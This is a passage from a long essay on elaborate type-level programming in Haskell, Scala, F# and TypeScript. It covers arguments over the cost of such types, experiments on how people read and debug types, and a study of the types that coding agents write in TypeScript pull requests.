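The conditions for using an instance come before the `=>`. The first instance returns a flat list unchanged. Its condition uses a type family, `ElementOf`, to require that the elements are not lists. The second instance, for lists of lists, removes one layer with `concat` and calls `flatten` on the result, so it needs another instance for that result.

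Suppose a line under review contains `flatten readings`, where `readings` has the type `[[[Int]]]`. GHC searches for the code as follows:

1. `[[[Int]]]` has the form of both instances. The `OVERLAPPING` mark lets GHC choose the more specific one, for nested lists, which needs an instance for `[[Int]]`.
2. `[[Int]]` also has both forms. GHC chooses the nested instance again and now needs one for `[Int]`.
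3. `[Int]` fits only the flat instance, whose condition holds, so the search ends.

The line therefore runs `concat` twice, although `concat` appears nowhere near it. If someone changes the type of `readings` to `[[Int]]` in another file, the same line runs `concat` once. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines would see the new type but not the line whose behavior it changed.

Haskell limits the difficulty by rejecting overlapping instances by default. It is designed so that the same type always selects the same instance, so a reader who finds one that fits can usually stop looking. Code that uses the `OVERLAPPING` pragma loses some of this simplicity. Finding the instance can still be hard, because Haskell modules import instances without naming them.

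Lindley and McBride mention that some people are nervous about "unwritten programs being run". They are enthusiastic, and use instance search to have GHC prove that a sorting function returns its output in order, with no proofs visible in the code. That is a good result, but when a search fails, the programmer has to reconstruct steps that nobody wrote down. The same is true of traits in Rust, where researchers have tested how well programmers understand the errors.

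### Implicits in Scala

Scala's search is more visible in one respect, because the function that needs the extra code lists it as a parameter. The caller leaves the argument out and the compiler fills it in. Křikava, Miller and Vitek (2019), in *Scala Implicits Are Everywhere*, explain this with a function that describes values as text. Without the bodies, the definitions are roughly:

```scala
def show[T](x: T)(implicit ev: Show[T]): String
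implicit val shapeShow: Show[Shape]
implicit def listShow[T](implicit ev: Show[T]): Show[List[T]]
```

For the call `show(List(Shape(3), Shape(4)))`, the compiler needs a `Show[List[Shape]]`. `listShow` can make one, but it has an implicit parameter of type `Show[Shape]`. `shapeShow` has that type, so the compiler completes the call as `show(List(Shape(3), Shape(4)))(listShow(shapeShow))`. Scala 3 replaces `implicit` with `using` for a parameter that the compiler should fill and `given` for a value that it may use. This makes the definitions easier to tell apart, but the call looks the same.

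The compiler looks first among the names available at the call, including imported ones, and then in places associated with the types involved. An import can therefore change a result, as in this example, adapted from the same study:

```scala
trait HasSize { def size: Int }
class Box
object Box { implicit class Small(box: Box) extends HasSize { def size = 1 } }
object Extras { implicit class Large(box: Box) extends HasSize { def size = 2 } }

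new Box().size // 1
```

Class `Box` has no method `size`, so the compiler converts the object to a `Small`, which has one. If someone adds `import Extras._` above the last line, the compiler uses `Large` instead and the result changes from 1 to 2. If they then define any local variable called `Large`, even an unrelated one, it hides the imported name and the result goes back to 1.

Implicit conversions like these can surprise even a reader who has all the code on screen. In a puzzle that Křikava and colleagues reproduce, a program defines a conversion from numbers to playing cards and an implicit deck that contains only the ace of clubs. The expression `1.isInDeck` crashes, although it looks as if it should turn 1 into the ace of clubs and find it in the deck. A Scala list can act as a function from positions to elements, so the compiler uses the deck as the conversion. The program then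 looks up position 1, which is past the end because positions start at 0. In the newer Scala 3 style, conversions have a dedicated type, `Conversion`, which a list doesn't have.

Křikava and colleagues measured how common implicits are in 7,280 Scala projects from GitHub, which contained 18.7 million lines of code. They had to compile every project because the source text doesn't show which calls use implicits. Of the projects, 98.2% used implicits and 78.2% declared some. The compiler had filled in code for 8.1 million of the more than 29.6 million calls, or 27.2%. The names it inserted totalled about 55 million characters.

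Most of these calls are much simpler than the examples above. The median call had one inserted argument, and many came from test frameworks or from standard shorthand such as `1 -> 2` for a pair. The largest number of insertions in one call was 5,695, but that call was in a project that explores type-level programming. Excluding Scala itself and related projects, only 270 projects declared functions that use implicits to prove facts about types. The study therefore shows that Scala readers constantly depend on code they can't see, but it doesn't show that they constantly have to trace that code. It also covers only Scala 2 and measures what the compiler does rather than how long people take to understand it.

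Scala's tools compensate for some of this. The standard library's `map`, which applies a function to every element of a collection, once had such a complicated signature that users protested. The documentation tool gained a feature that let library authors display a simpler, handwritten signature in place of the real one. The editor IntelliJ IDEA can show the arguments that the compiler inserts, which helps a lot with debugging, but Křikava and colleagues found that this slowed the editor down in files with many implicits. IntelliJ also uses its own version of the implicit search, which sometimes gives different results from the compiler's.

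Scala 3 can compute types directly, too. Its match types choose a result by comparing a type with a list of patterns:

```scala
type Innermost[X] = X match
  case List[t] => Innermost[t]
  case Any     => X
```

`Innermost[List[List[Int]]]` removes two layers and gives `Int`, like the TypeScript type of the same name. But the Scala compiler moves past a pattern only when it can show that no value could fit both the type and the pattern. It stops at the first case for `Innermost[Iterable[Int]]` and leaves the type unevaluated, because an `Iterable`, which is anything that a program can loop over, might turn out to be a list. A reader would expect the second case to apply, since the type `Iterable[Int]` is not a `List`, and a TypeScript conditional type would take the "no" branch.

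### Types that change what a program does

In TypeScript, a mistake in `PathValue` never changes what `getPath` returns. GHC also removes types before the program runs, but only after using them to select instances. Lindley and McBride's function `vtrunc` shortens a list to the length given in its result type. When they apply it to a list of four numbers and annotate the result as having length two, it returns the first two numbers. Changing the annotated length to three would make it return the first three.

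This makes types harder to skip when reading Haskell and Scala, but it also makes some mistakes in them easier to catch. Unlike a test of `getPath`, a test of `flatten` or `show` will fail if the types make the compiler choose code that gives the wrong output. A pull request that changes only type annotations can change how a Haskell or Scala program behaves, though not a TypeScript one, so the reviewer has to check whether any instance or implicit depends on the changed types.

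## Are elaborate types worth their cost?

Programmers have argued about elaborate types for years, mostly in blog posts and forum threads. When they call a type too complex, they may mean that it is hard to write, that it makes code hard to use, or that it makes a change hard to review. A type can cause some of these difficulties without the others. `getPath` takes effort to write, and a reviewer has to compare its return type with its loop, but anyone can call it with a correct path. Nearly all the evidence in the dispute is professional experience rather than measurement, and very little of it comes from reviewing a particular change.

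### Callers who give up and write `any`

In *Hyper-Typing*, Scanferla complains mainly that elaborate types make libraries hard to use. He coined the term for libraries that pursue perfect type safety until their types are too complex to understand. He admits that he often does this himself, because each step seems reasonable. An author adds one constraint so that a particular mistake causes an error, then another so that callers see the right hint in their editor. The result works well until callers do something the author didn't expect and get "walls of inscrutable text".

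He also argues that such types can make programs less safe. Suppose a programmer writes a function that displays a form field's error messages. If the library gave fields a simple, slightly inaccurate type, the checker would still catch a misspelled property in that function. But if the programmer has to write out a type like `FieldMeta`, with its 17 parameters, they may use `any` instead, and then the checker won't catch such mistakes.

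Whether a library's users lose safety overall depends on how many resort to `any` and how many mistakes the elaborate type catches for the rest. Scanferla gives no figures for either. Callers can often avoid `any`. TypeScript accepts an object if it has the properties a type lists, so the function could ask only for an object with a list of error messages. That signature would also be easy to review, but its author would first have to find out what a field contains, which Scanferla struggled to do.

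The usual defence of elaborate types is that a library's author does the hard work once and many callers benefit. In TanStack Form, for example, callers supply default values and get the right type for every field. Scanferla calls this "honestly impressive", but he prefers libraries with less accurate types, or tools that generate types from a schema.

Defenders add that simpler types can leave more work for applications. Reasonably Polymorphic's *Elm Is Wrong* (2016) makes this case against Elm, a language for web applications that has no type classes. In Haskell, the function that adds an entry to a dictionary has this signature:

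```haskell
insert :: Ord k => k -> a -> Map k a -> Map k a
```

`Ord k` requires the keys to have an order, and programmers can define one for their own types, so a card game can use its cards as keys. In Elm, the set of comparable types is built into the compiler, so the game has to convert every card to something like a number first. An Elm user in the forum thread *Wondering about Typeclasses* agrees that type classes would mostly help people who write packages, but thinks doing without them is only a small burden. The user has sometimes had to write another set of standard functions, but says this has "never been hard or time consuming".

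Hiding elaborate types behind simpler ones can limit what callers can do. In Edward Kmett's lens, a Haskell library for reading and changing parts of nested data, a lens for `user` and one for `age` are both functions, so Haskell's ordinary dot for combining functions joins them as `user . age`. This does much the same job as the path `"user.age"`, without a type that has to parse text. In an interview for Serokell's *Functional Futures*, Kmett says that a later attempt to make such types more opaque lost both this use of the dot and the ability to combine an accessor with kinds of accessor its author had never heard of.

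Defenders also answer the complaint about error messages. Programmers can avoid unreadable compiler errors by moving the check to runtime, where they control the wording. Writing on the mailing list for Boost, a large collection of C++ libraries, Liber (2011) pointed out that runtime checks are usually much less thorough and said he would rather have a painful message early. This is a good argument when the type catches the mistake, but `getPath(data, "user.agee")` passed the type check.

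### Don Syme's objections

F# is a functional language for Microsoft's .NET platform. In September 2021 its designer, Don Syme, commented on a request to "support type classes or implicits", and *F# Weekly #37, 2021* (Tihon, 2021) listed the discussion of his comment among the week's news. Syme objected to type-level programming "of any kind", so his points apply to much more than type classes.

He was worried about who would gain influence. Quenneville (2021), in *Who is empowered by your API design?*, quotes his prediction that such features can favor people with deep expertise in abstract mathematics and disempower programmers who aren't interested in it. Syme didn't want a language where "the most empowered person in the discord chat is the category theorist". (Category theory is a branch of mathematics that inspired several Haskell abstractions.)

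Quenneville explains this with two terms from gaming. The skill floor is the least skill that someone needs to be effective, and the skill ceiling is the point beyond which more skill brings little benefit. In his view, type classes would raise both. Experts could do more with F#, but less experienced programmers would find it harder to use. Even people who never write a type class would have to read other people's.

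In *What F# Knows About Functors and What Comes Next*, Stadnicki replies that F# programmers already rely on the behavior that these abstractions describe. Lists, optional values and asynchronous computations all have a `map` function, which applies another function to the values inside. But F# programmers can't directly write a function that accepts anything with a `map`. That would require higher-kinded types, which let a type parameter stand for a container such as `List` instead of a complete type such as `List<int>`. Stadnicki still thinks Syme's position is "arguably the right one for a mainstream language".

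Haynes (2025), in *HKTs Dialectic Analysis*, weighed up higher-kinded types for his own compiler. He had two kinds of data stream, each with its own version of common functions, and higher-kinded types could have let them share one. He kept the duplicates because each was easy to understand and he expected the compiler to merge the repeated machine code. Merging makes the program smaller, but a programmer who finds a mistake in one version still has to correct it in the other.

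Syme also thought programmers would waste time on classification. In the part of his comment quoted at Future of Coding, an online community, he describes people arguing, sometimes dogmatically, about the "right" way to organise type classes. *Thoughts on type class implementation*, by a Haskell programmer, partly supports him. It says that Haskell programmers are very tempted to build hierarchies of classes, and that the one in Haskell's standard library is "very questionable". Konrad Hinsen, replying at Future of Coding, defended hierarchies that people discover rather than design, such as the one from integers to real numbers.

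Hinsen was more impressed by Syme's point that editors don't support debugging for type-level programs. He no longer wants to use tools that require him to "mentally simulate their inner workings". A reader of `PathValue` has to do that, so of Syme's objections, this one applies most directly to reviewing.

*Don Syme on type-level programming* (Kortela, 2022) sums up the remaining objections as slow compilation, confusing errors and time spent on "meta-code instead of actual code". The Haskell table library whose types took more than two billion evaluations shows that slow compilation is a real risk. Syme's claims about communities are harder to test. Kortela gives them weight because Syme has spent his career making static types work for application programming, but they are still one expert's judgment about what can happen.

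Syme's main objection to type classes was not that .NET couldn't support them. *Classes for the Masses (Extended Abstract)*, by Russo, Windsor and colleagues, describes a natural and efficient way to represent them on .NET. Syme had also drawn on type classes when he designed F#. According to *Sadek Drobi interviews Don Syme about the history of F#* (2009), he took care to separate out the proven foundations of such features.

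F# 7 later added a limited feature of this kind, which lets an interface require operations such as addition so that library developers can write arithmetic code once for many number types. Microsoft (2022) advised against using the feature in application code, or in library code whose specification might change significantly, and made the compiler warn anyone who declares such an interface. This advice leaves the feature to developers of stable libraries, who can use it to do difficult work on behalf of many callers.

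### The case for boring Haskell

Haskell programmers had a similar argument about their language, with more emphasis on teams. Michael Snoyman, vice president of engineering at the software company FP Complete, wrote a "Boring Haskell Manifesto" in 2018 and published it about a year and a half later to help get Haskell into more organisations. FP Complete recommends a "novelty budget" and tools that deliver 80% of the value without a struggle for the last 20%.

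The Simple Haskell initiative argues that "fancy Haskell" usually takes more time to understand and limits who can contribute. It also suggests asking how far a technique's complexity will spread through a codebase. By that standard, a type family that stays inside one module is much less of a problem than a type that every caller has to mention.

*My Thoughts on Haskell in 2020*, an essay that 박준규 published in English translation, has a similar message. Its author doesn't want people to need a doctorate to work on a team's code, and adds that a lower barrier gives companies more people to hire. The author thinks moving to Haskell from a conventional language already makes code much safer, and fancy types add only a little more. The essay contrasts four hours spent on a beautiful type-level solution with ten minutes spent on a boring one, perhaps with some tests.

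Those times are rhetorical and cover only the writing. A complete comparison would include the time colleagues later spend reading the type or maintaining the tests, and any mistakes the type prevents in future code. For the length-indexed `filter`, at least, the comparison favors the boring solution, because callers learned no more about the length from the extra types than they would have from an ordinary list.

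In *The types got you*, Karpov (2019) describes maintenance work he saw as a consultant at Tweag, a software company. He reports that the most common theme across many of its projects in the previous year was the high cost of "entirely incidental complexity", meaning complexity that the problem didn't require. He says that many people can get advanced types to compile, but find it much harder to predict whether those types will slow down development, put off new team members, or catch more bugs than simpler code would.

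Karpov calls his evidence "anecdata" and names no project or type. He also complains about teams that reinvent solutions or choose tools because they are written in Haskell, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty came from types. Consultants may see more troubled projects than most programmers do.

A reply also called *Simple Haskell* distinguishes simplicity in the small from simplicity in the large. A codebase made of functions that are each easy to read can still be hard to understand as a whole, for example if the same rule appears in many places. The author also asks whether complexity is mostly a matter of familiarity, and compares fancy Haskell to a four-year degree that is worth the difficult start. But the author cares about how easy a language is to teach, and grants that the simple style has merits there.

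Unfamiliarity explains part of the difficulty, since someone who has learned what `keyof` means can read it quickly everywhere. But a reader who has learned the notation of `PathValue` still has to trace the type to find out what it returns for a new object and path.

Defenders also say that the complexity is already in the problem and that types only make it visible. This is partly true of `getPath`. A user can be missing, and the repaired `PathValue` shows that possibility while the `any` version hides it. But the rule that square brackets turn off distribution has nothing to do with users or ages, and a reader has to know it only because the author chose to compute the type.

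*Extreme Haskell* treats the choice as a compromise between how well code communicates and how much safety it needs. Kazak (2021), in *Why exactly I want Boring Haskell to happen*, doubts that one language can suit everyone and proposes splitting Haskell into two languages, each with its own compiler.

Writers and reviewers can want different things from type classes. *Scrap your type classes* (2012), a Haskell for all post, proposed replacing every class with an ordinary data type that holds the functions, which programmers then pass as a normal value. A reviewer could see from each call which code it uses, so a call like `flatten readings` would be much clearer, but writers would have to include the extra arguments at every call. In *Haskell's type-classes*, a thread on an OCaml forum, a participant who rarely misses type classes still agrees that passing everything explicitly is much more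 unwieldy. The 2012 post's author later took a softer position and kept the post online as a critique of excess.

### Precise types that stay simple

Some of the best arguments for precise types concern simple ones. Reasonably Polymorphic's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Type System* argues that a reader can often learn more from a general signature than from a specific one. A Haskell function of type `[Int] -> Int` takes a list of integers and returns an integer, which could be the sum, the length, or the first element. If its type is `[a] -> Int`, where `a` can be anything, the function can't add up the elements or return one of them, because they may not be integers. The post concludes that the only non-trivial possibility is the length. The function could also return twice the length, but the signature still rules out a great deal.

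Such signatures also help people find code. The post's author wanted a function that repeats an operation until some condition holds, and searched for its type on Hoogle, a search engine for Haskell libraries:

```haskell
(a -> Bool) -> (a -> a) -> a -> a
```

The first result was `until`, which did exactly that. This is evidence that types can help someone understand and use a library, but the signature has only one type parameter and involves no type-level computation. The argument is also weaker in TypeScript, where a function can test at runtime whether each element is a number, so a function from a list of anything to a number could add up any elements that are numbers.

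Alexis King's essay *Parse, don't validate* (2019) shows how an equally simple type can replace repeated checks. Suppose a program must not continue with an empty list. Adapted slightly, King's two ways to check this are:

```haskell
validateNonEmpty :: [a] -> Maybe ()
parseNonEmpty    :: [a] -> Maybe (NonEmpty a)
```

`Maybe` means the result may be missing, which here happens when the list is empty. Both functions perform the same test, but the first reports only success or failure. Later code still has an ordinary list, so it must test again or rely on a comment that the list can't be empty. The second returns a `NonEmpty a`, which consists of one element followed by an ordinary list. Code that receives a `NonEmpty a` can take its first element without another test.

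King advises doing this kind of conversion where data enters the program, so that all later code can rely on the more precise type. One runtime check remains, and the conversion still needs a test, because a mistaken version could drop elements or reject every list. But the type removes the need for further checks and for comments that could go out of date.

`NonEmpty` prevents the same crash as the length-indexed `Vec`, without type-level numbers or type families. It doesn't record the exact length, so it can't guarantee that joining two lists gives a list of the right size. In TypeScript, the equivalent is `[T, ...T[]]`, a list with at least one element. A reviewer can work out what either type guarantees from its definition, without tracing a computation.

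## What have studies with human readers measured?

Researchers have tracked the eyes of people reading annotated code, asked students to extend generic classes, and timed programmers looking for type errors in Rust. These experiments give some idea of when people use types and when types hinder them, but none involved reviewing a pull request.

### Whether readers look at annotations

In *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026) tested whether people read type annotations. They recruited 26 participants, most of them undergraduates, and obtained usable data from 22. Those 22 had been programming for a mean of 4.57 years, and ten described themselves as inexperienced or very inexperienced with TypeScript.

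The participants read eight pieces of TypeScript code, describing what four of them did and looking for a bug in the other four. The pieces ranged from 39 to 594 lines and included a two-dimensional vector, functions for copying files, and part of an editor plugin. The researchers prepared two versions of each piece, one with type annotations wherever TypeScript allows them and one with none, and each participant saw only one version. An eye tracker recorded how often and how long participants looked at lines containing a declaration or an annotation.

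Participants did not reliably look at those lines more when the annotations were there. The strongest evidence of an effect came from the description tasks, with a p-value of 0.07. If annotations made no difference, a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The piece of code people were reading mattered more than the annotations did, and they rarely looked back at the declarations in either version.

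Annotations didn't improve the answers either. Participants described the code correctly in 28 of 44 cases with annotations and in 28 of 44 without. They picked the line that needed fixing in 9 of 44 cases with annotations and 12 of 44 without, which is well within what chance would produce. Yet when the researchers asked for opinions afterwards, 23 people said that annotations help them understand code, and 21 said they prefer to use them. (Since 23 is more than the 22 participants in the analysis, the survey apparently includes people whose eye data the researchers couldn't use.)

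I would be careful about concluding that people ignore types. With only 22 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured looks at whole lines, so in `let output: string`, a look at the name counted the same as a look at the annotation. Flint and colleagues add that participants may have taken in some annotations too quickly for the tracker to detect, or through peripheral vision.

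Two of the bugs were also too hard for the results to show much. Only one participant found the faulty line in a program for balanced trees, and nobody found the one in the 594-line file. Seventeen people had the annotated version of that file, and only 5 had the other.

More importantly, the study covered only ordinary annotations. A reader can often guess that `output` is a string from its name or the next line, so they lose little by skipping the annotation. They can't guess what `PathValue` returns for an optional property. Participants might have spent much longer on a type like that, or they might have skipped it too. If reviewers skip such types, they could easily miss an incorrect one, such as `T[keyof T]` as the return type of `get`.

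There is some evidence that people use types when learning an unfamiliar library. Luu's *Literature review on the benefits of static types* quotes the abstract of an experiment by Spiza and Hanenberg with 20 participants. The participants worked with a library whose source code contained type names that no type checker enforced. The names alone made them faster, but a single wrong name made them measurably slower than having no names.

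This doesn't contradict the eye-tracking study, because someone who has to find out what to pass to an unknown function needs type names more than someone describing a short program. The result about wrong names is worrying for elaborate types like `PathValue`, because the compiler doesn't check those against the function body either, and a mistake in a computed type is harder to notice than one in a name. The experiment didn't include wrong computed types, though, so we can only guess whether they slow people down as much as wrong names do.

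### Using and extending generic types

Java had no type parameters until version 1.5. Before that, programmers used what are now called raw types, which don't record what a collection contains:

```java
List users;         // elements can be anything
List<User> users;   // every element is a User
```

With the raw version, a programmer who takes an element out of the list has to know that it is a `User` and write a cast, Java's equivalent of a type assertion. *Do Developers Benefit from Generic Types?*, a 2013 experiment, compared the two styles as participants used an undocumented library, fixed type errors, and extended a hierarchy of generic classes. Generic types helped participants use the library but made the hierarchy harder to extend. They had no detectable effect on how long it took to fix type errors.

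Of these experiments, this one comes closest to separating using a type from building on it. A caller who sees `List<User>` learns what is in the list. Extending a generic hierarchy was harder, probably because anyone who adds a class has to decide what each type parameter should be and satisfy any restrictions on it. Scanferla had similar trouble when he tried to build on TanStack Form's types.

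The evidence for these effects is weaker than this summary suggests. Shape of Code's *Evidence for the benefits of strong typing, where is it?* (2014), a blog post that reanalyses the data, finds that generics had no significant effect by themselves, only in combination with other factors, such as the problem or the order in which a participant used the two styles. That is compatible with the original result, since generics that help with one task and hurt with another can have no overall effect. Order, however, matters because each participant solved the same problem twice, once in each style, and could learn from the first attempt.

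Differences between participants were also large. Most participants were students, and a Shape of Code post suggests that people with under 100 hours of programming experience may find type checker error messages more confusing than helpful. Its author believes strong typing is useful and thinks small problems hide its benefits, because types are most useful for organising large amounts of code.

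Luu left this experiment out of his review because it didn't seem to add much. That is reasonable if the question is whether static types are better than dynamic ones. For elaborate types, the contrast between using and extending is useful, but only as a hint. `List<User>` is about as complex as the signature of `first`, and a reader can understand it without tracing any computation.

### Preferring an inaccurate type

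People who write type declarations sometimes decide that accuracy isn't worth it. Many JavaScript libraries contain no types, so a separate repository, DefinitelyTyped, hosts declarations for thousands of them. Nothing formally connects a declaration to the library's code, so the two can disagree. Hoeflich, Findler and Serrano built a tool called Scotty to find such disagreements (*Highly Illogical, Kirk*, 2022). According to the paper's abstract, Scotty turns a package's types into contracts, which are checks that run with the program, and places them between the library and its tests. If a test makes the library return something its declared type doesn't allow, the contract fails.

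According to Flint and colleagues, this work also found that developers sometimes prefer unsound declarations, which allow a value to differ from its type at runtime. For example, a developer could declare that `getPath` always returns a number for `"user.age"`, even though the user may be missing. The signature would be shorter and callers wouldn't have to handle a case they think will never occur, but a program could crash if it did.

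This fits Scanferla's preference for simple, slightly inaccurate types. But developers could prefer an unsound declaration because it is easier to read, because it is more convenient to call, or because correcting it would cause errors in programs that already use it. A preference among people who maintain declarations also doesn't show that readers understand the unsound version better, since Flint's participants preferred annotations but did no better with them.

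### Finding a fault in a search that nobody wrote down

The clearest evidence that people find type-level computation hard comes from Rust. The Rust compiler searches for an implementation of a trait much as GHC searches for an instance of a type class, and when the search fails, the programmer has only an error message to work from. *An Interactive Debugger for Rust Trait Errors* (Gray, Crichton and Krishnamurthi, 2025) tested whether showing programmers the search itself helps them debug.

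One of their examples uses Bevy, a library for writing games. A programmer writes a function that updates a timer, and Bevy calls it and supplies its arguments:

```rust
fn run_timer(mut timer: Timer) { timer.0 += 1; }
```

The parameter should have the type `ResMut<Timer>`, which tells Bevy to supply a shared timer that the function may change. The function is fine by itself, but Bevy's `add_systems` rejects it after this search:

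1. `add_systems` accepts only functions that Bevy can run as a "system", so the compiler looks for a way to treat `run_timer` as one.
2. A function qualifies if each of its parameters implements a trait called `SystemParam`.
3. `ResMut<Timer>` implements `SystemParam`, but `Timer` doesn't, so the search fails.

The error message covers only the first step. It reports that the function "does not describe a valid system configuration" and doesn't mention `SystemParam`. Something can be a system in more than one way, and when a search branches like this, the compiler reports the point where it branched without explaining why each branch failed.

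Gray and colleagues built Argus, an editor extension that displays the search as a tree. It first lists the failed requirements at the ends of the branches, with those that are probably easiest to fix at the top, and lets the programmer unfold the steps that led to each one. For the timer, it shows that `Timer` needs to implement `SystemParam`.

Twenty-five Rust programmers took part in the test of Argus, with a median of 11 years of programming experience and 3 years of Rust. Each had four programs to repair, two with Argus and two without, and up to ten minutes for each. The programs averaged only 62 lines but used much larger libraries. Participants could search the web or ask an AI assistant with or without Argus.

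| | With Argus | Without Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault | 84% | 38% |
| Median time to find it | 3 min 3 s | 9 min 58 s |
| Fixed the fault | 50% | 32% |
| Median time to fix it | 8 min 7 s | 10 min |

The difference in finding faults was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The exact speed-up depends on the time limit, because the researchers counted unfinished attempts as ten minutes. The effect on fixing faults was smaller. A simple test gave a p-value of 0.07, and one that accounted for differences between participants gave 0.03. A programmer who knows that `Timer` doesn't implement `SystemParam` knows where the problem is, but still has to discover `ResMut` to fix it.

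Without Argus, very few participants read the whole error message, and in the tasks where the search branched, they realised in only 29% of cases that the crucial trait was involved. With Argus, several participants felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and some investigated things that weren't wrong. In a separate collection of 17 programs with difficult trait errors, the median search tree had 2,554 nodes and the largest had 36,794.

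The researchers chose the tasks themselves, and the tasks resembled the examples that had inspired Argus. However, they based the tasks on mistakes that other people had reported, and invented two small libraries so that some tasks wouldn't depend on previous experience. All the participants also read a tutorial and saw a demonstration of Argus before they started.

Without Argus, experienced programmers who knew that a short program contained a type error usually couldn't find it in ten minutes, even with an AI assistant available. Part of the difficulty comes from the compiler's messages rather than the types, because Argus helped by changing only what people could see. But nobody repaired an equivalent program with simpler types, so the study doesn't show how much time the traits added compared with, say, a runtime check and a clear message.

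Reviewing also differs from debugging. By the time a pull request reaches a reviewer, the compiler's search has usually succeeded, so there is no error to investigate. In the Haskell example `flatten readings`, the reviewer needs to know which code the compiler selected, but may not realise there is anything to look up. A tool that displayed successful searches might help, but these participants only worked on failed ones.

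### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments changed a conditional type, a mapped type or a type family while leaving the rest of the program alone. Flint and colleagues describe theirs as the first known study of how type annotations affect reading behavior, so there may not be much research on the more elaborate kinds. An experiment to fill the gap would have to separate two things that usually come together: how precise a type is, and how much computation it takes to read. A simplified version of the list-picking function from the TypeScript 5.8 beta makes this possible:

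```ts
type Mode = "one" | "many";
type Results = { one: string; many: string[] };

// A: imprecise
function pick(items: string[], mode: Mode): string | string[]

// B: precise, with a lookup table
function pick<M extends Mode>(items: string[], mode: M): Results[M]

// C: precise, with a conditional type
function pick<M extends Mode>(items: string[], mode: M):
  M extends "many" ? string[] : string
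```

Versions B and C give callers the same information, so if people take longer to read C, precision can't be the reason. Comparing A with B shows how much precision helps when the types are easy to read. The experiment would also need harder types, such as `PathValue` and `FieldMeta`.

The choice of questions matters because some common measures of understanding are poor. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five senior software engineers to agree on a ranking of eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. They then gave the same code to 44 students and compared 14 measures with the experts' ranking. The time students took to answer questions about what the code does with a given input matched the ranking best. Ratings of difficulty and written summaries matched it only weakly, and questions about syntax, such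 as how many loops there are, had either no correlation with it or a negative one.

The eye-tracking study used written summaries for its description tasks, so the identical scores with and without annotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Studies also commonly measure opinions. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies that compared different ways of writing code, such as recursion and loops. Thirty asked participants for their opinions, and nine of those measured nothing else.

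A good timed question for the missing experiment would therefore be "What is the type of `pick(names, "many")`?" Arvan and colleagues tested this kind of question on code rather than types, so a small pilot should check that it also works for types. The pilot would also show whether the tasks are too hard, which would have been useful to know about the 594-line file.

Reviewers have to decide whether to approve a change and rarely have to name a type, so the main task should be to review small pull requests, all of which compile. Some would be correct. In others, the function would return a list when the caller asked for one item, with an assertion hiding the mistake, or the type itself would be wrong. The researchers would record how many faults reviewers found, how many correct changes they rejected, and how long they took. Wrong rejections matter because a reviewer who distrusts every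 conditional type would catch all the faulty ones but also reject correct changes.

Participants should be people who use TypeScript at work, and the researchers should record how familiar they are with conditional types. Each person would review functions with types of each kind, to account for large differences between people, but never the same function twice, to avoid the learning effect in the Java experiment. Half the reviews should take place in an editor that shows computed types and half in a plain-text view of the changes. If conditional types slowed people down only in plain text, better review tools would be enough. If reviewers missed more faults with C than with B even in an editor, authors would have a good reason to use a lookup table whenever possible.

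## Do coding agents write more elaborate types than people do?

In TypeScript pull requests from 2025, coding agents on average used more than twice as many kinds of advanced type features as people did and added nine times as many uses of `any`. Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026) reported these figures in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, which they describe as the first empirical analysis of the subject. This suggests that agents write more elaborate types, but the feature count also includes ways of avoiding the type checker, and the agents' changes may simply have been larger.

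### How the comparison worked

The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). A curated subset of 33,596 pull requests covers projects with more than 100 GitHub stars and includes the changed lines. The dataset also has a smaller sample of pull requests by people.

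Most pull requests have little to do with types, so Lee and colleagues filtered them in two steps. They first used text pattern matching to keep pull requests that changed a TypeScript file and had either type syntax in the changed lines or a word such as "generic" or "nullable" in the title or description. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each remaining change was really about types, for example because it replaced `any` with a specific type, and used a second prompt to check that judgment. This left 545 pull requests from agents and 269 from people.

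The researchers also tested the filters on 50 pull requests they had labelled by hand. The text patterns found 85% of the type-related ones but classified only 74% of the sample correctly. After adding GPT-4o, the researchers found no mistakes, although an error rate of a few percent could easily go unnoticed in a sample of 50. Because the filters select changes that are about types, the results are weak evidence about the types agents write in their everyday work.

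Lee and colleagues counted the different advanced type features in each pull request. People averaged 2.66, while the agents' averages ranged from 5.50 for OpenAI Codex to 6.74 for Claude Code. The gap between agents and people was 1.45 standard deviations, large enough that a few extreme pull requests are unlikely to explain it.

Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and people 0.24 times. Lee and colleagues describe agents as nine times "more prone" to use it, but a ratio of averages doesn't show how many pull requests were affected. The gap between the averages was only 0.32 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 6, nearly three times the agents' mean. Since a count can't be negative, most agent pull requests probably added `any` only a few times or not at all, and a small number added it many times.

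Agents also removed `any` from existing code. Cursor added it 2.46 times as often as it removed it, and OpenAI Codex 2.34 times as often. But GitHub Copilot, another of the five agents, removed it more often than it added it.

### What the feature count includes

The count combines two groups of features. Lee and colleagues call one group patterns, meaning constructs that keep type checking in place. They call the other anti-patterns, meaning escape hatches such as type assertions and non-null assertions. A non-null assertion is an exclamation mark that makes the checker treat a value as present even if it might be null or undefined. Both kinds of assertion appear in this example:

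```ts
const user = data.user!;
const age = user.age as number;
```

These two lines contain two of the counted features, but no type that a reader has to work out. A reviewer might want to know why the user can't be missing, which is a question about the program rather than the type language.

`PathValue` uses conditional types, `infer` and a template literal type. A count of distinct features would give it about three points, with nothing extra for recursion or nested conditionals. `FieldMeta` might get one point for having type parameters, although it has 17. A pull request that uses several simple features in different places could therefore score higher than either type.

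Text patterns are also a poor way to find elaborate types. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns may miss "deeply nested generic structures", because a pattern matches text without analyzing how it is nested. A program that parsed the code could measure the depth of nested conditions or detect types that refer to themselves. Either agents or people could have written the missed structures, so it isn't clear whose count would rise more if they were included.

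Lee and colleagues report, with a chart comparing the constructs, that agents used each one more than people did. That is some evidence that the total isn't made up only of assertions. But neither the text nor the tables give separate figures for conditional types or mapped types, which would come closest to answering the question. Lee and colleagues also suggest that agents use advanced constructs where they "may not be necessary", but didn't test this, for example by checking whether a simpler type would have given callers the same information.

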